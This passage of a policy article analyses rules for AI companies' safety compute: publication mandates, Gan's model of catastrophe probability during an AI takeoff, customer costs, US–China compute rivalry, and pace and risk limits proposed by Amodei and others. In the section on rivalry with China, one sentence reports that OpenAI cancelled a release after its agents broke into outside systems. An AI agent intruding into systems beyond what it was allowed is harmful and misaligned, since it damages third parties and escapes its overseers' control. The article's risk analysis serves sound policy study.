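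Lifland and colleagues would require a company to publish all the code and results from its safety allocation, with limited exceptions. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published everything, not decide which research counted as safety. The company could still use that compute to improve its models' capabilities, but competitors would get the results too, and outsiders would notice flagrant violations.

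Requiring publication gives companies less reason to cheat, but it doesn't ensure that the research is useful. A company could meet a 25% minimum by running large, uninteresting experiments and publishing them in full. Some valuable work, such as research on how to defeat a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish. The more exceptions the rule allows, the more research auditors would still have to classify. Any capability advances that a company published would reach Chinese developers as well as American ones.

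Publication seems the better rule for a minimum because it removes most of the gain from mislabelling. A ceiling requires classification, but auditors do not need to be as precise.

### Who should give up the compute

Neither kind of rule specifies where additional safety compute should come from. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Gan's model covers a single AI company over a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its compute doubles every six months.

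Let *F* be the level of capability, *x* the share of compute for capability research and *K* total compute. Capability improves at the rate

pace = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The function *φ* rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, halving the research share cuts the pace to 71% of its original level, not 50%. This delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months because compute keeps growing.

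The danger in any month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of spending another month at a given level of capability, and *k* is the danger of each step to a higher one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. If the safety share is *s*, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(*s*/5%)].

At the normal 5% safety share, half of a company's learning about safety comes from models it has already released and needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Raising the share to 14.8% therefore makes learning only 36% faster. After 18 months, the danger is 12% of what it would be with no safety knowledge, compared with 21% at a 5% share.

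#### The fall from 75% to 51%

Gan's regulator may take away at most 11.5% of the value that customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. It may not delay any level of capability by more than a year, because a rival might overtake the company. The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, within those limits.

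| Policy | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|
| 5% for safety throughout | 75.0 |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7 |
| More for safety early and less later, taken from customers | 51.0 |
| Same, but taken partly from capability research if customers can't use more compute | 50.1 |

More than two-thirds of the fall from 75% to 51% comes from the larger safety share, and the rest from better timing. The best customer-funded policy starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety and returns to 5% about halfway up the capability scale. Total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so 5% at the end is about as many chips as 40% at the beginning.

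ptd would instead raise the safety share as models improve. Gan gets the opposite result because knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger, while the customers' compute becomes more valuable as models improve. Later spending could be better if safety research became much more productive during the period. In Gan's model it would have to become more than three times as productive, which AI agents that do safety research might conceivably achieve.

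When the probability at full speed is 25%, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14%. In both cases the policy removes about 49% of the total danger accumulated over the period. The results differ only because Gan assumes a different level of danger in each, so the 14% figure is not a separate finding about safer conditions.

#### The threshold for taking it from customers

An extra unit of safety compute reduces danger about 25% more when it is taken from capability research than from customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn. But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the takeoff period ends.

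The loss from that wait depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, finishing early is valuable, and taking safety compute from customers removes about 35% more danger per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research. If they could use none of it, taking it from capability research removes about 32% more. The two sources are equally good when customers would get 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. Above that share, customers should give up the compute, and below it, capability research should also contribute.

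#### What rests on calibration

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes it as the upper end of a range. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, a figure adapted from the same example. The model's results are therefore not evidence that safety research works well, because the model assumes it does.

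Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed policy with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. People setting budgets should therefore not quote the fall to 51% as the expected effect of more safety compute.

The threshold hardly depends on the starting probability, but it is sensitive to several other assumptions:

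| Assumption | Threshold (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5 |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 60.9 |
| Capability research uses 35% of compute | 46.6 |
| Capability research uses 65% of compute | 97.4 |
| Pace is proportional to research compute | 41.1 |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0 |
| Customers' benefits level off more slowly | 42.9 |
| Customers' benefits level off faster | 239.9 |

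A threshold above 100% means that capability research should contribute compute regardless of how much customers could use. Some of these alternatives are realistic. Gan infers from Anthropic's share registration filing that paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, it should contribute in every case, so Gan concludes that a company like this should slow capability research before taking more compute from customers. That conclusion is tentative, because the filing doesn't show how much of the 73% went to research.

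The model also supports spending money to classify safety research by whether it also advances capabilities. Gan tests fixed policies that a regulator must choose before knowing how safety research works. A fixed policy does almost as well as one chosen with full information if safety work doesn't improve capabilities, but if it does, the wrong choice can raise the probability of catastrophe by about six percentage points at the 11.5% limit. Knowing whether safety work advances capabilities would eliminate that added risk, while knowing whether it was unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

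Gan's equation for the pace of research can also be used to check Dean and Larsen's estimate of a one-year delay. Under the equation, cutting capability compute from 66% to 15% at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays its end by about nine months, and cutting it to 20% delays it by about seven. These results are reasonably close to their estimate, though the 18-month figure itself came from the AI Futures Project.

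### What customers would lose

Under the November plan, customers get more compute immediately but wait longer for better models. Gan measures their benefit as the square root of the product of compute and model quality, so 2.7 times as much compute is worth as much to them as models that are 2.7 times as good. If quality rises tenfold over 18 months, customers are better off until their models are about eight months behind what they would otherwise have had. A one-year delay would eventually leave them worse off.

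That calculation assumes that customers could use that much more compute, and any they did not want would bring them no benefit. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, which suggests they could use at least some. But the 70% minimum in the August proposal is about 2.6 times the most that Anthropic's paying customers received in early 2026, and the company might have to cut prices sharply to sell that much.

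The square root also does not show who would lose. Someone who uses AI to write code would gain from cheaper access to present models, but a patient waiting for a treatment that only a better model could discover would not. Jones's work on medical progress suggests that even a one-year delay could lead to many deaths. Supporters of a ceiling have to argue that the reduction in risk outweighs these losses.

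### Rivalry with China

Opponents of a slowdown worry that American companies would lose their lead to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, replies that their research lead is only a few months and that the larger American advantage is in compute. According to Parrack, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

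Parrack therefore thinks American companies could limit their research and still match China's speed or stay ahead, while using the rest of their compute for safety, security and customers. A slower pace might also set companies back less than it seems, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke into outside systems. Time spent on security also protects the lead, which is worth little if China can steal the models.

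This reply is stronger for a loose ceiling than for the one Dean and Larsen propose. Suppose the Chinese company uses the same 66% of its compute for capabilities. An American company that cut its own share to 20% would have about 6% more capability compute than its rival. At 15% it would have 20% less, and its research would be about 11% slower. To keep twice its rival's capability compute, it could not cut its share below about 38%.

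The comparison looks better for the United States at the national level. With a 15% ceiling, American companies together would still have about twice China's total capability compute, though it would be split among competing projects. Parrack recognises that the argument could weaken if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't, or if export controls on chips failed.

A slower American frontier would also slow China somewhat. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The simple comparison of compute therefore underestimates the ceiling, though nobody has measured by how much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival that starts six months behind and benefits from the leader's progress, but its inputs describe a scenario and don't estimate what either country can do.

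A domestic ceiling also leaves the chips in place, so a company that abandoned a 15% limit could more than quadruple its capability compute almost immediately by taking chips back from customers. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's international plan, which would pause progress in software while countries built up large amounts of compute. It argues that the additional chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed.

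### Limits on pace and risk

Amodei proposes slowing AI development rather than fixing a share of compute for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that spending more on preventing risks was not enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. The law Amodei outlined in November would combine embedded evaluators, risk assessments and audits with a speed limit on AI that improves AI and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

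An earlier framework from Anthropic already called for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator, but the speed limit goes further. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a new model made research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would delay progress by about three days and a 90-day wait by about 18. If the model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be five times as long, so the rule has more effect when AI is accelerating its own development.

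Lifland and colleagues suggest a much stronger version, in which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. By the same arithmetic, companies would lose nearly two months of progress if each new model made research 20% faster.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks and was meant to allow time to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Lifland's analysis gives a reason to expect less than six weeks of actual slowdown. If researchers keep finding better methods while a training run waits, the company can use them all at once when training starts. The delay could also raise safety's share of compute without any additional safety work, as could the end of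 any big training run.

Rules based on pace still require a way to decide how slow development must be. Ideally, Lifland and colleagues would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then choose the cheapest way to stay below it, which might be more safety research, a slower pace or a less efficient but safer kind of model. Unlike a quota for safety compute, this limit would give the company no reason to run useless experiments.

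Nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk with any confidence. The limit is also high, since it adds up to about 11% over a year. Assessors who disagreed by a factor of three could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same company may continue, and a government could pressure them to give the answer it wanted. Chip-hours are much easier to count, but a company can meet a compute rule and still build something dangerous.

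Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the new rules, and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He also doubts that a company can lead by example while racing to build superintelligence, because competitors copy its racing as well as its precautions.

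A compute share could also come first and a risk limit later. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with simple rules that the government could enforce with little preparation, then moving to a risk limit once there are assessors who can apply it.
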